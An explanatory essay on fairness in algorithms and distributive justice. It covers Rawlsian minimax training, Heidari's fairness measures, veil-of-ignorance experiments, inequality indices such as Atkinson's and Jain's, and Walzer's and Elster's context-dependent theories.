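Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained it on 366,361 tweets, which earlier researchers had sorted by estimated dialect into African-American English and Standard American English. They made ten versions by combining two training methods with five mixtures of the dialects. Each of 1,000 online workers copied out ten tweets in one dialect using one version, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would continue from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly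 for the majority dialect.

This is good evidence that minimax-style training can help a minority with little harm to the majority, but the test was artificial in two ways. The researchers assigned workers to a dialect, so the people copying African-American English did not necessarily speak it. The researchers also used the survey answers to simulate people leaving the service over time, rather than observing real departures.

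Unexpectedly, users assigned the minority dialect were more satisfied under the new method than those assigned the majority one. The workers' comments suggest that they valued a correct guess at a slang word more than a correct guess at a common word, while the training program counted both the same. So prediction error was an imperfect measure of how well the software served people.

Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to any group that has suffered discrimination. For example, a rich applicant who defaulted through bad luck would have a high loss because the model had predicted a high probability of repayment. An attacker could also feed the system unusual data that appears to come from a poorly served minority. They say their approach inherits the standard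 criticisms of Rawls's theory, including Harsanyi's, and leave the debate over whether he was right to others.

### Deciding what each person is owed

Heidari and colleagues start from equality of opportunity instead of maximin. They give each person two numbers: D, the benefit the person ought to receive given the things they can be held accountable for, and A, the benefit they actually receive. The difference, A − D, is what the person gains or loses from the model's mistakes. A model meets their Rawlsian condition if people with the same D have the same chances of each gain or loss, whatever their race, sex or other irrelevant features.

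By choosing D and A in different ways, they recover several familiar fairness measures.

| Measure | What a person is owed (D) | What a person gets (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same for everyone | The prediction |
| Equal true and false positive rates | The true outcome | The prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The size of the error |
| Predictive parity, for both approvals and refusals | The prediction | The true outcome |

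The table is useful because it makes the measures' hidden assumptions explicit. A lender that aims for equal true and false positive rates assumes that all applicants who would repay are equally deserving of a loan, and that all who would default are equally undeserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that whether someone repays may itself reflect past injustice. Equal accuracy has a more obvious defect because it treats overpaying and underpaying an employee as the same kind of error.

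Predictive parity doesn't fit the Rawlsian condition, because what people are owed would depend on the model. Heidari and colleagues connect predictive parity to luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck. The economist John Roemer's version of luck egalitarianism compares people by their rank within their own group. Suppose Alice has five years of education and Anna has three, while Ben has seven and Bob has five. Alice should have the same job prospects as Bob under the Rawlsian condition, because they have the same education, but the same prospects as Ben under Roemer's, because each is the most educated of their sex.

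On this view, the conflict between fairness measures is a conflict between moral assumptions. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so engineers seldom need to satisfy all the measures at once. This answers the impossibility result well if people can agree on what applicants are owed, a question Heidari and colleagues leave to experts, the people affected and democratic debate.

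A measure can be called "Rawlsian" without following Rawls's theory. Anyone free to choose D and A can derive many measures from the same formula, including ones Rawls would have had no reason to accept. A measure based on repayment is one example, because repayment depends partly on a person's upbringing, and Rawls's fair equality of opportunity is meant to offset the effects of upbringing.

Heidari and colleagues then propose measuring the average benefit of the group that benefits least, which is closer to the difference principle. The engineer maximises this while keeping the model's overall error below a set limit. The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts violent crime, using data from 1,994 American communities. When they allowed more overall error, the worst-off group's benefit rose, but so did the differences between the groups' errors. A rival method nearly eliminated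 those differences but left the worst-off group with much less benefit.

The researchers made up the formulas for benefit, as they acknowledge, and the formulas largely determine the result. Going from the worst possible prediction to the best adds between 2 and 5 points of benefit for a neighbourhood where most residents are not white. For a mostly white neighbourhood, the same change never adds benefit and can take away half a point. The experiment shows that equal errors and a high minimum benefit can be different goals, but it isn't evidence about how crime predictions affect real neighbourhoods.

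### Who is worst off?

In the earlier lending example, the system makes 24 mistakes among the 100 applicants in group A, lending to 12 people who default and refusing 12 who would have repaid. It makes 12 among the 100 in group B. Minimax training on these errors would therefore concentrate on group A, whose applicants already get twice as many loans and are twice as likely to be able to repay.

Which group is worse off depends on what we count. In each group, 20% of the people who would repay are refused a loan, so neither is worse off by that measure. If we count the loans that people receive and repay, group B is worse off, with 24 against 48. Engineers who use minimax therefore still have to choose which error to minimise, and here that choice decides which group gets help, although defenders of minimax say that it saves engineers from an arbitrary choice among parity measures.

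Rawls avoided part of this problem by using primary goods, not errors, to identify the least advantaged. *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out that he gave priority to the total or average benefit of a fairly broad class of people, not just the very worst-off individuals. Software that focuses on whichever small group currently has the highest error follows a stricter rule than Rawls's.

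In an insurance scheme, for example, a customer might pay a $500 premium, suffer a $10,000 loss and make a valid claim that the insurer's software wrongly rejects. She loses $10,500, when without insurance she would have lost $10,000. No system is free of errors, so if customers like her count as the least advantaged, maximin forbids insurance. To avoid this absurd result, we have to define the least advantaged more broadly, or judge people's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer a loss. Either choice is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the minimax formula.

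It is also unclear who belongs behind the veil. The training data for a program that scores defendants contains only groups of defendants, but the program's mistakes also affect future victims of crime, defendants' families and the taxpayers who pay for jails. Rawls could include everyone because he was designing a whole society. An engineer has to choose whom to include, and a minimax program gives no weight to anyone left out.

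Even the right people behind the veil might not choose maximin. Rawls defended that rule only for unusual choices in which the probabilities are unknown and some results may be intolerable. A system that recommends films makes small decisions that users can easily reverse, and most people would accept some bad suggestions in exchange for an occasional discovery. A betting program that followed maximin would never place a bet. Medical and criminal decisions are more like Rawls's case because a mistake can ruin a life. But engineers who design systems for these decisions usually have estimates of the error rates. They need those estimates to distinguish a system that jails a hundred harmless people for each dangerous one it releases from a system that releases a hundred dangerous people for each harmless one it jails.

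The philosopher Derek Leben's *AI Fairness* (2025) sets out a theory of justice for algorithms, inspired by Rawls, that contains more than a rule about the worst-off group. Miller's *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice* lists autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact among its core principles. Systems should avoid using irrelevant attributes and reach a "minimally acceptable level of accuracy". Leben accepts that companies must choose between conflicting measures, and he discusses when fairness is worth the sacrifices it requires. This is a more promising way to use Rawls because it considers more than prediction error. A minimum level of accuracy is also easier to test than maximin, although somebody has to set the minimum.

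### Two fair systems, one worse result

Suppose two separate systems affect two groups, the Northerners and the Southerners. The designers of each system can choose between two options, and higher numbers mean greater benefits.

| | Northerners | Southerners |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| System 1, unequal option | 1 | 5 |
| System 2, equal option | 2 | 2 |
| System 2, unequal option | 5 | 1 |

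Maximin selects the equal option in both systems, since its lowest figure is 2 and the unequal option's is 1. Each group ends up with 4 in total, but would have had 6 if the designers had chosen the unequal option in both systems. The two teams each followed maximin correctly, yet together they made everyone worse off than necessary.

Franke's *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* (2024) argues that the difference principle does not aggregate, so each system can satisfy it while their combined effect does not. Equality does aggregate, because if two groups get equal amounts from every system, their totals are also equal. A published reply, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), agrees that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

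A defender of minimax can reply that the example assumes benefits from different systems can be added together, which is plausible for two scholarships but not for a scholarship and a wrongful arrest. The example also depends on the groups' disadvantages offsetting each other. If the Northerners came out worst under every option of every system, their total would be the lowest, and each team that raised their share would raise that total. Local maximin would then give the right answer. The failure may be uncommon in a society where the same people do badly in schools, banks and courts.

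But that reply works only if each team protects the group that is worst off in society. A team that looks only at its own error rates may protect a different group, as the lending example showed. To know which group to protect, the team needs information from outside its own system.

The defender could instead ask the two teams to choose together. Maximin applied to all four combinations selects the pair of unequal options, which gives each group 6. This is closer to Rawls, whose principles apply to the basic structure as a whole. A single program that set every citizen's taxes and benefits might count as part of that structure, but even its designers would have to consider how it interacts with wages, housing and the rest of the economy.

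An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) draws a more radical conclusion from Rawls's focus on the basic structure, suggesting that some unfairness may always be built into algorithms because of how they work. This goes too far if it rests on Rawls alone, because other standards of fairness might fit a lender's software even if his principles don't.

### Volunteers behind a veil

Theorists disagree about what people would choose behind the veil, so researchers have tested it experimentally. Beginning in the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer studied dozens of small groups of students, usually five to a group, in the United States, Canada and Poland. The students discussed several principles for distributing income and tried to agree on one. They knew that the experimenters would then randomly assign each of them to an income class and pay them accordingly.

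Nearly four in five groups chose to maximise average income above a guaranteed minimum. Hardly any chose the difference principle, and few chose to maximise the average with no minimum. The students seem to have shared Rawls's fear of ending up very poor but not his indifference to gains above the minimum.

The students' principle recommends different economies depending on the minimum. In the three economies from the discussion of the difference principle, the poorest third earn $20,000 (Equal), $25,000 (Moderate) or $15,000 (Steep). With a minimum of $15,000, the students' principle selects Steep, which has the highest average. With a minimum of $20,000, it rules out Steep and selects Moderate, which the difference principle also selects. Rawls had considered this kind of mixed principle and objected that people need some way of setting the minimum. If they set it by asking how much the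 poorest could have, they may be using the difference principle without noticing.

A newer set of experiments appears to favour Rawls. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants. The participants played a game in which members of a group gathered wood, some from fields full of trees and others from sparse ones. Before playing, they chose one of two principles for an AI assistant: maximise the group's harvest by helping mainly in the dense fields, or help the worst-off members. Those who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew, and more often mentioned fairness when explaining their choice. Differences in attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the results.

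These findings are compatible with Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. Participants in the newer studies had no option that combined a guaranteed minimum with a high total, so someone who wanted that might well have chosen to help the worst-off. Neither experiment supports the strict rule in the minimax formula, which would accept any loss to the majority for the smallest gain to the worst-off group.

It is also hard to draw conclusions about justice from such votes. A volunteer who doesn't know which field she will get still knows her sex, her religion and how much she dislikes risk, all of which Rawls's veil hides. She is also choosing rules for a short game rather than a constitution she will live under. Rawls could therefore dismiss an unfavourable result, but his followers can't treat a favourable one as proof. If a vote leaves out people the system will affect, even a unanimous result doesn't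 give them a reason to accept it.

Experiments are better suited to testing whether people will stand by a principle after they learn how it affects them, which Rawls also cared about. Weidinger and colleagues found that participants who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice once they knew their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is some evidence that the veil helps people reach agreements they will keep, although keeping their choice meant giving up only part of their winnings in a game.

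## What must be settled before a distribution can be scored as fair?

In the wood-gathering game, the experimenters decided in advance to count each player's harvest over one short game. Anyone who scores a real distribution has to make similar decisions that are harder to defend. The scorer must decide what is being shared, what pattern the shares should follow, which differences people are responsible for, and whom to compare with whom. Philosophers disagree about all four, and changing the answer to any one can turn a perfect score into a poor one.

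### Equal shares of what?

Suppose Asha and Ben have $100,000 a year to divide. Asha has a disability, and she gets half as much happiness, or utility, as Ben from any income. (Ben's utility is the square root of his income in thousands of dollars, and Asha's is half the square root of her income in thousands.) She would also have to spend $30,000 on equipment and assistance to get around as easily as he does. Here are four ways of treating them equally, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

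| What to equalise | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 50 |
| Utility gained from one more dollar | 20 | 80 |
| Total utility | 80 | 20 |
| Ability to get around, and the income left after paying for it | 65 | 35 |

Each division is equal by its own standard. The 20–80 split is the utilitarian one. Total utility is highest when an extra dollar would add the same amount for either person, so Asha, who gets less happiness from money, receives less of it. Sen (1979) used a similar case in *Equality of What?* to argue that utilitarianism can leave a disabled person doubly worse off.

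Rawls's difference principle, applied to income, gives a 50–50 split. Asha gets nothing extra for a disability, because Rawls compares people's primary goods, not what they can do with them. He defended this by saying that hard cases distract our moral perception by making us think of distant people whose fate arouses pity. Sen answered that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Health, climate, working conditions and even body size also affect what people can do with the same goods, so the problem extends well beyond a few hard cases.

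Equalising total utility helps Asha only as long as she is unhappy. If she were cheerful enough to be as happy as Ben on the same income, the standard would require a 50–50 split, even though she still couldn't get around. It would also give extra money to someone who needs champagne and caviar to feel as content as other people do with a sandwich and a beer.

Sen proposed comparing "basic capabilities", people's ability to do basic things such as move about, feed themselves adequately and take part in community life. This explains why Asha has a claim to the $30,000 whatever her mood. But capabilities are harder to add up than dollars, and Sen admitted that combining several of them into one index is a serious problem and that the weights would depend on the culture.

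Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 for equalizing resources. He imagined castaways who divide an island's goods by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. The result passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own, which one could check by asking them. Dworkin also counted physical and mental powers as resources. Since these can't be auctioned, he would pay disabled people the amount of insurance cover that people would have bought if everyone had faced the same risk of disability. Asha might get more or less than $30,000, depending on how much cover people would have bought.

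### Equality, priority or enough

People who agree on which good to distribute may still disagree about how to distribute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025), egalitarians treat departures from equality as suspect until someone justifies them. But strict equality can be disastrous. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024), citing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives an example in which ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive and there are only 40 units. All ten would die if they received equal shares of four units, while eight would survive if they received five units each.

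Sufficientarians such as Frankfurt hold that what matters is whether people have enough, and that inequality has no moral importance in itself once everyone does. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. They would rather give $100 to a poor person than to a rich one, but they see nothing good in taking $100 from the rich person and burning it. Maximin is the extreme version of this view, in which the worst-off person's gains always come first.

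These views can conflict even in simple cases. Suppose three people could share 30 units of income as 4, 13 and 13, or as 6, 6 and 18.

| Standard | 4, 13, 13 | 6, 6, 18 | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between highest and lowest | 9 | 12 | 4, 13, 13 |
| Lowest income | 4 | 6 | 6, 6, 18 |
| Number of people with at least 5 | 2 | 3 | 6, 6, 18 |
| Number of people with at least 10 | 2 | 1 | 4, 13, 13 |

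Even two sufficientarians can disagree if one thinks 5 is enough and the other thinks 10 is. Prioritarians can also favor either distribution, depending on how much extra weight they give to the worse off.

### Choice and luck

Mia works 20 hours a week at $20 an hour. Noor works 40 hours at $10, and Paul works 40 hours at $20. Mia and Noor each earn $400 a week and Paul earns $800, so a measure of income inequality would show no gap between Mia and Noor and a large one between Mia and Paul.

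Luck egalitarians might say the reverse. If people choose their hours but wages are a matter of luck, Mia and Paul are equals and Noor is worse off than both. But if Mia works part-time because she has to look after a sick parent, a reason that a payroll database won't record, the gap between her and Paul may be unfair.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that luck egalitarianism is too harsh on people who choose badly, since it appears to let society abandon an uninsured driver who caused his own crash. She argued that the point of equality is for people to stand as equals in society, which doesn't require equal shares of any particular good. If she is right, a score of who has what is at best indirect evidence of whether people stand as equals, and only to the extent that large gaps in wealth let some people dominate others.

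### Whom to compare with whom

Suppose that in each of two couples, one partner has $50,000 a year and the other has $10,000. The couples are equal if we compare households, at $60,000 each, but if we compare individuals, two people have five times as much as the other two.

The result also depends on the period over which shares are compared. If a firm pays junior staff $30,000 and senior staff $60,000, pay is unequal in any given year, but people who spend their whole careers there may all earn the same in total. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two further questions: whether equality concerns people's starting points or how their lives turn out, and whether it applies within a state or across the world. A country could reduce inequality among its own citizens while the gap between them and poorer foreigners grew.

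### Debts, claims and a kidney

The philosopher John Broome argued in 1990 that fairness consists in satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a duty owed to the person who has it, so not every reason for giving somebody a good is a claim. A hospital has a reason to treat a scientist whose work may save others, but it doesn't owe her treatment on that ground. Needing a good doesn't always give someone a claim to it either. Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour she has helped, but on very few other people.

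*How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) illustrates the formula with debts. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, and it is fair to pay half of each debt, 10 and 30. On Broome's theory it would be just as fair to pay 5 and 15, because each creditor would still get the same proportion of what he is owed. Romeo ought to pay more, but Broome thinks this is for a reason other than fairness.

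Wintein and Heilmann disagree, saying that leaving Abram short is unfair to him whatever Benvolio gets, and they add a requirement to satisfy such claims as far as possible. This seems closer to how people use the word "fair", since few creditors would call Romeo fair for keeping half of his money. It also fits the earlier distinction between being treated worse than others and being treated worse than one is owed.

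The same payments can be unobjectionable in another case. Anna works one day a week on a joint project and Beta works three, and the project ends up worth 20. Paying them 5 and 15 gives each her fair share, whereas paying Abram and Benvolio 5 and 15 leaves three quarters of each debt unpaid. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the claims as well as the amounts paid.

A kidney can't be divided in proportion to the strength of patients' claims. Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to the only kidney available. A hospital that gave it to neither would treat them equally, and Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair. But it would waste the kidney, and the benefit of saving one patient outweighs the loss of fairness. Tossing a coin is the next fairest option because it gives both patients the same chance. If one claim were twice as strong as the other, a lottery would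 give the patients chances of two thirds and one third, although critics of Broome doubt that anyone could calculate such weights.

Whether the two claims are equal may depend on what they are claims to. Piller notes that a young patient has a stronger claim than an old one if people have a claim to a reasonably long life, but age makes no difference if they have a claim only to medical treatment.

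After the operation, one patient has a kidney and the other doesn't. The result would be the same if the surgeon had skipped the coin toss and given the kidney to a friend. As with the two card games, no measure of the outcome can distinguish these cases. Rawls counts any result of a fair game as fair, but Broome thinks some unfairness remains even after an honest lottery, because the patient who lost had just as strong a claim.

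### Scoring incomes

Measurement becomes much easier once people agree on the answers. Suppose they decide to compare the yearly incomes of individuals, to ignore the causes of any differences, and to give extra weight to the poor. They can then use the Atkinson index, which the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970. For incomes x₁ to xₙ, Statistical Odds & Ends' *What is the Atkinson index?* (2021) gives the formula as

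A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ (average income)

where ε is a number expressing aversion to inequality. (When ε is exactly 1, the geometric mean of the incomes replaces the expression before the division sign.) A score of 0 means perfect equality, and higher scores mean more inequality.

If the incomes are 4, 13 and 13 and ε is 2, the exponent 1 − ε is −1, so we take the reciprocals of the incomes, which are 0.25, 0.077 and 0.077. Their average is about 0.135, whose reciprocal is 7.43. With ε set to 2, a society where everyone had 7.43 therefore counts as just as good as the actual one, where the average is 10. The score is 1 − 7.43/10, or 0.257. By this measure, the society could lose 25.7% of its income and be no worse off if it shared the rest equally.

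| Aversion to inequality (ε) | 4, 13, 13 | 6, 6, 18 | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.071 | 4, 13, 13 |
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.135 | 4, 13, 13 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 0.229 | 6, 6, 18 |

The ranking flips when ε is about 1.4. Moving from 4, 13 and 13 to 6, 6 and 18 gives the poorest person 2 more, takes 7 from the person in the middle and gives the richest 5 more. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight the poorest person's gain gets, which ε sets. If one person has half the income of another, an extra dollar for the poorer one counts 1.4 times as much when ε is 0.5, and four times as much when it is 2. As ε grows without limit, only the lowest income matters, as under maximin.

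Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, found that rankings of actual countries were highly sensitive to the choice of ε. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Atkinson Index* explains ε by describing what happens as it approaches 0 and as it approaches 1. An analyst who tried only values between 0 and 1 would always find the distribution 4, 13 and 13 more equal.

This sensitivity reflects value judgements that the index makes explicit, which *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality* (Creedy, 2021) counts as a major feature. Two analysts who disagree can at least trace their disagreement to a single number. But the index leaves other judgements implicit. Multiplying every income by ten leaves the score unchanged, so a sufficientarian couldn't use the score to tell whether the person with 4 has enough to eat.

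### Scoring a computer network

Engineers faced the same problem when many users began sharing computer networks. Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*, proposed an index that network engineers know as Jain's index. If n users receive amounts x₁ to xₙ, it is

(Σx)² / (nΣx²)

The index is 1 when everybody gets the same amount and falls to 1/n when one of n users gets everything. If some users split everything equally and the rest get nothing, the index is the fraction of users who got something. For example, dividing $20 equally among 100 people scores 1, while giving $2 each to ten of them scores 0.1.

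The score is still 0.1 whether the distributor picks the ten by race, as Jain and colleagues allow in their example, or draws their names from a hat. Likewise, the distribution among the patients who needed a kidney would score 0.5 whether the hospital tossed a coin or took a bribe.

Jain and colleagues divided the problem into choosing what to measure and calculating how equal it is, and offered their formula only for the calculation. In a simple model of theirs, several users send data along the same path, and each has a limit on how many packets can be in transit. If three users have a limit of 1 and a fourth has a limit of 3, the fourth sends data three times as fast as each of the others, and the index for speed is 0.75. But they all wait equally long for a response, so the index for response time is 1. Speed matters more when people are transferring large files, and response time when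 they are typing commands.

They also allowed for unequal entitlements. If one customer pays twice as much as another, engineers can divide each customer's allocation by what that customer paid before calculating the index. The same adjustment works for Romeo's debts. Without it, paying 20 to each creditor scores 1 and paying 10 and 30 scores 0.8. Dividing each payment by the debt owed reverses these scores. The adjusted index also gives 1 for paying 5 and 15, so it measures fairness in Broome's sense but not what Wintein and Heilmann want to add.

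Now suppose that ten connections share a link with a capacity of 10 megabits per second, and each gets 1. The index across connections is 1. But if Ann holds nine of the connections and Bill holds one, she gets 9 megabits per second and he gets 1, so the index across users is 10² ÷ (2 × 82), or 0.61. Ann could open 90 more connections and take 99% of the capacity, and the score across connections would still be perfect.

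In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), the network researcher Bob Briscoe objected to the way engineers shared out internet capacity. He wrote that calling it fair to give every connection the same speed is like calling food rations fair because the boxes are the same size, however many boxes each person gets. He also thought this approach ignored time. If a refugee camp divides each loaf equally among the people in the queue, someone who joins every queue gets far more bread than someone who joins only one, and we can't tell whether the first person is needy or greedy without knowing their history.

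Briscoe wanted to hold users accountable for the congestion they cause rather than give them equal speeds. If two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry 450, a tenth of their traffic is excess. Over half a second, they are responsible for 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. A user who sent data only when the line was quiet could send a great deal and be responsible for almost no congestion.

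Briscoe's objection to counting connections is hard to answer, because connections have no interests and anyone can create more of them. His alternative is more debatable, because it assumes that a fair share is what people pay for. A Rawlsian would question that if some people can't afford to pay. Briscoe tried to accommodate such views by letting organisations redistribute capacity internally, so that a university could give every student the same amount. The Network Working Group published a reply that defended rough equality between connections as an appropriate goal for ordinary traffic, though not the only possible one.

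### How the failures fall

The Atkinson and Jain indices depend only on the amounts, not on who receives them. Hertweck and colleagues describe six people who earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In the first version, members of group A earn 10, 30 and 50 and members of group B earn 20, 40 and 60. In the second, everyone in B earns 30 or less and everyone in A earns 40 or more. Both indices give the same scores in the two versions, and the lowest wage is also the same. Yet if the two groups are equally talented and motivated, the second version looks much worse.

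A theory of distributive justice describes an ideal distribution among individuals, such as equal shares or enough for everyone. Real systems always fall short of that ideal, and the shortfalls may affect mainly one group. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that whether a system meets the ideal and how its shortfalls are spread need separate tests. In their view, the fairness criteria that computer scientists use test how the shortfalls are spread and don't define the ideal.

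A system can pass either test and fail the other. If a teacher's students all deserve a B but everyone in one small group gets a C, most grades are right and the overall departure from the ideal is slight, but that group bears all of it. If a bank clerk decides on loans by tossing a coin, no group fares worse on average, but about half of the people who deserve a loan don't get one.

This account explains the lender example from the beginning. If the ideal is a loan for everyone who would repay, the system fails 20% of those people in each group, so its failures are evenly spread and true positive rate parity is the right test. If the ideal is a loan for every applicant, the system fails the 40% of A and the 70% of B whom it refuses, and demographic parity is the right test. The lender has to decide who ought to get a loan before choosing between the tests.

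Hertweck and colleagues also warn against applying a principle about individuals to group averages. Suppose people need 10 units to survive. In one group of 100, 95 people have 10.1 units and five have nothing, so the average is about 9.6. In another group of 100, 95 people have 9.9 units and five have 100, so the average is about 14.4. A rule that every group's average must reach 10 would pass the second group, where 95 people lack enough to survive, and fail the first, where five do. We should instead compare the share of each group that has enough.

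They make a similar objection to Heidari and colleagues' proposal to help the group with the lowest average benefit, because it can neglect very badly off people who belong to a prosperous group. Rawls might be less troubled by this, since he also compared typical members of broad classes. But an engineer who cares about the worst-off individuals would have to examine how people fare within each group.

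The argument persuasively explains what parity measures can do, but it makes the engineer's job harder. The two tests can conflict, and Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance them as a moral choice. Someone also has to decide how evenly the failures must be spread, which raises the question of pattern again. Suppose everyone in one group has enough and 90% of another group does. The system would fail a requirement that equal shares of both groups have enough, but it would pass a requirement that at least 90% of each group does. The engineer could meet the equality requirement by pushing a tenth of the better-off group below the threshold.

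## Why do some theorists hold that fairness depends on the setting?

Several philosophers and social scientists think fairness depends on the setting. In their view, no single rule about what people should get shares of, and in what pattern, can be used to score every hospital, employer and lender. They don't all mean the same thing by "depends on the setting", and one version of the idea is no obstacle to measurement.

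Suppose a company sells a ranking program to a hospital, which uses it to choose patients for kidney transplants, and to a firm, which uses it to choose among job applicants.

In the mildest version of the idea, the same principle needs different inputs in different settings. If both customers want to choose the people who will produce the most benefit, the hospital enters the years of life each patient would gain and the firm enters each applicant's expected output. Both can then use the same measure, which divides the benefit from the people chosen by the most that any choice could have produced. If the ten patients who would benefit most would gain 80 years between them and the ten the program chose would gain 72, the program scores 90%.

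A stronger version is that different goods need different principles. Perhaps kidneys should go to the sickest patients and jobs to the most able applicants. The hospital's 90% would then be little evidence of fairness, since the sickest patients may not be the ones who would gain the most years. A programmer could put both principles into one formula, with a switch for the kind of good, but whoever set the switch would be choosing the principle, and 90% would mean different things at the hospital and the firm.

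The strongest version of this view is that the people concerned decide what is fair. If patients, doctors and taxpayers agreed to allocate kidneys by waiting time, waiting time would be the fair criterion for them, and another country could be equally right to choose a different one. A formula fixed in advance would become wrong whenever people changed their minds. A theorist can accept that different goods need different principles but reject this version, for example by holding that medicine should be allocated according to need everywhere, whatever local people think.

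Engineers who want a single measure with adjustable parameters can therefore accept only the mildest version.

### When money buys medicine

The political theorist Michael Walzer defends both of the stronger versions in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argues that nobody can say how to distribute a good without knowing what it means to the people who share it. Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books lists Walzer's conclusions about his own society: medicine should be distributed according to need, punishment and honours according to desert, higher education according to talent, jobs according to the needs of the employer, and wealth according to skill and luck in the market. For Walzer, each good has its own "sphere", the part of social life in which people distribute it.

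Inequality within a sphere doesn't trouble Walzer much. He sees injustice, which he calls tyranny, when success in one sphere brings success in another, as when a rich patient gets a kidney ahead of a sicker poor one. Another of his examples is George Pullman, the maker of railway cars, who built a town around his factory and tried to control his workers' lives as he controlled the machines he owned.

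A society without such tyranny has what Walzer calls complex equality, even if some people can afford yachts and others can't. Arneson (1990), in *Against "Complex Equality"*, described this as an attempt to refurbish the ideal of equality by redefining it. It isn't equality in the ordinary sense, because someone who was the ablest, luckiest and most deserving person in every sphere could have far more of everything without breaking any of Walzer's rules.

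Walzer's theory still allows some measurement of fairness. If medicine should go by need, wealth should make no difference among people who are equally ill. Suppose a hospital treats 90 of 100 rich patients and 60 of 100 poor ones, all with the same disease at the same stage. The gap is good evidence that money is affecting who gets treated. But an analyst has to know that need is the right criterion before making the comparison, and Dworkin denied that Walzer had any way to show that it is.

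American taxes paid for some medical care for the old and the poor, while the rich bought much better care. Dworkin pointed out that this practice could be read as distributing medicine by the market with some exceptions, as distributing it by need with some lapses, or as endorsing exactly the existing mixture. Walzer preferred the reading based on need and concluded that publicly funded services must be equally available to all citizens. Dworkin thought the long political quarrel over medical care showed that there was no shared understanding to appeal to.

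In a letter to The New York Review of Books that July, Walzer replied that people can disagree within a tradition. He wrote that both sides in the argument over affirmative action accept that jobs have something to do with talent and performance, but dispute what follows. He compared the critic to a judge who looks for the principle behind a body of past decisions, a view of judging he took from Dworkin's own work. Dworkin answered that when several principles fit the past about equally well, his ideal judge chooses the one closest to what justice requires in the abstract, which is the standard Walzer wanted to avoid.

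Dworkin has the stronger argument about contested goods. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, likewise objected that Walzer offers no clear method for resolving conflict. But many cases aren't contested. Hardly anyone defends selling public offices or punishing the poor instead of the guilty, and Walzer's theory explains what is wrong with both. It also implies that a transplant program would be wrong to move patients up the list for having a good credit score.

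A harder case is a society where everybody accepts a terrible practice. Dworkin reads Walzer as holding that a caste system is just in a society whose traditions accept it, though Walzer called this a very partial account of his views. Dworkin objected that justice is "our critic not our mirror", and that people may always ask whether a settled practice is fair. Walzer can reply that agreement has to be real, and that people at the bottom of a caste system may keep quiet because speaking up is dangerous. This reply covers many actual societies, but not those where the people at the bottom sincerely accept their place, perhaps because nobody ever taught them anything else. The objection counts heavily against letting local people settle what is fair, but it doesn't count against the view that medicine and jobs need different principles.

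### How institutions share out organs and layoffs

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster and collaborators in five countries studied how institutions allocate things that people mostly can't buy, including transplants, university places, public housing, adopted children and exemption from military service. He calls the subject local justice. Elster (2003), in *Desempleo y justicia local* ("Unemployment and Local Justice"), explains that it is local partly because transplant teams and personnel managers make the decisions, rather than central governments. These people also pursue efficiency in their own narrow terms. A doctor considers whether a kidney matches the patient's tissue, but not whether the patient will go back to work and pay taxes.

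Institutions also do not make up for bad luck elsewhere. A transplant team might favour a patient whose unusual genes make a good match rare, but it would never favour a patient because they had just lost a job. Walzer would approve of keeping the spheres apart. Yet a person who narrowly loses out at the nursery, the university, the hospital and the factory may have a very bad life, even though no institution has broken its own principles.

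The table compares some of the criteria that Elster found for organs and for layoffs.

| Criterion | Organs for transplant | Choosing whom to lay off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Waiting time earns points for a kidney in the US | Seniority protects workers in most labour markets |
| Need | US livers used to go first to patients about to die | Dependants count in many European countries, but not in the US |
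| Efficiency | A good match earns points for a kidney; the liver rules later moved this way | Firms want to keep their most skilled workers |

These findings support the view that principles vary with the good being distributed, but most institutions mix several criteria rather than use one for each good. When the US Army decided in 1945 which soldiers to send home first, it gave points both for combat medals and for having children. The criterion for a single good can also change with circumstances. Doctors in peacetime don't rank patients by their usefulness to society, but during the Second World War scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease, who could return to the front, ahead of soldiers with grave wounds.

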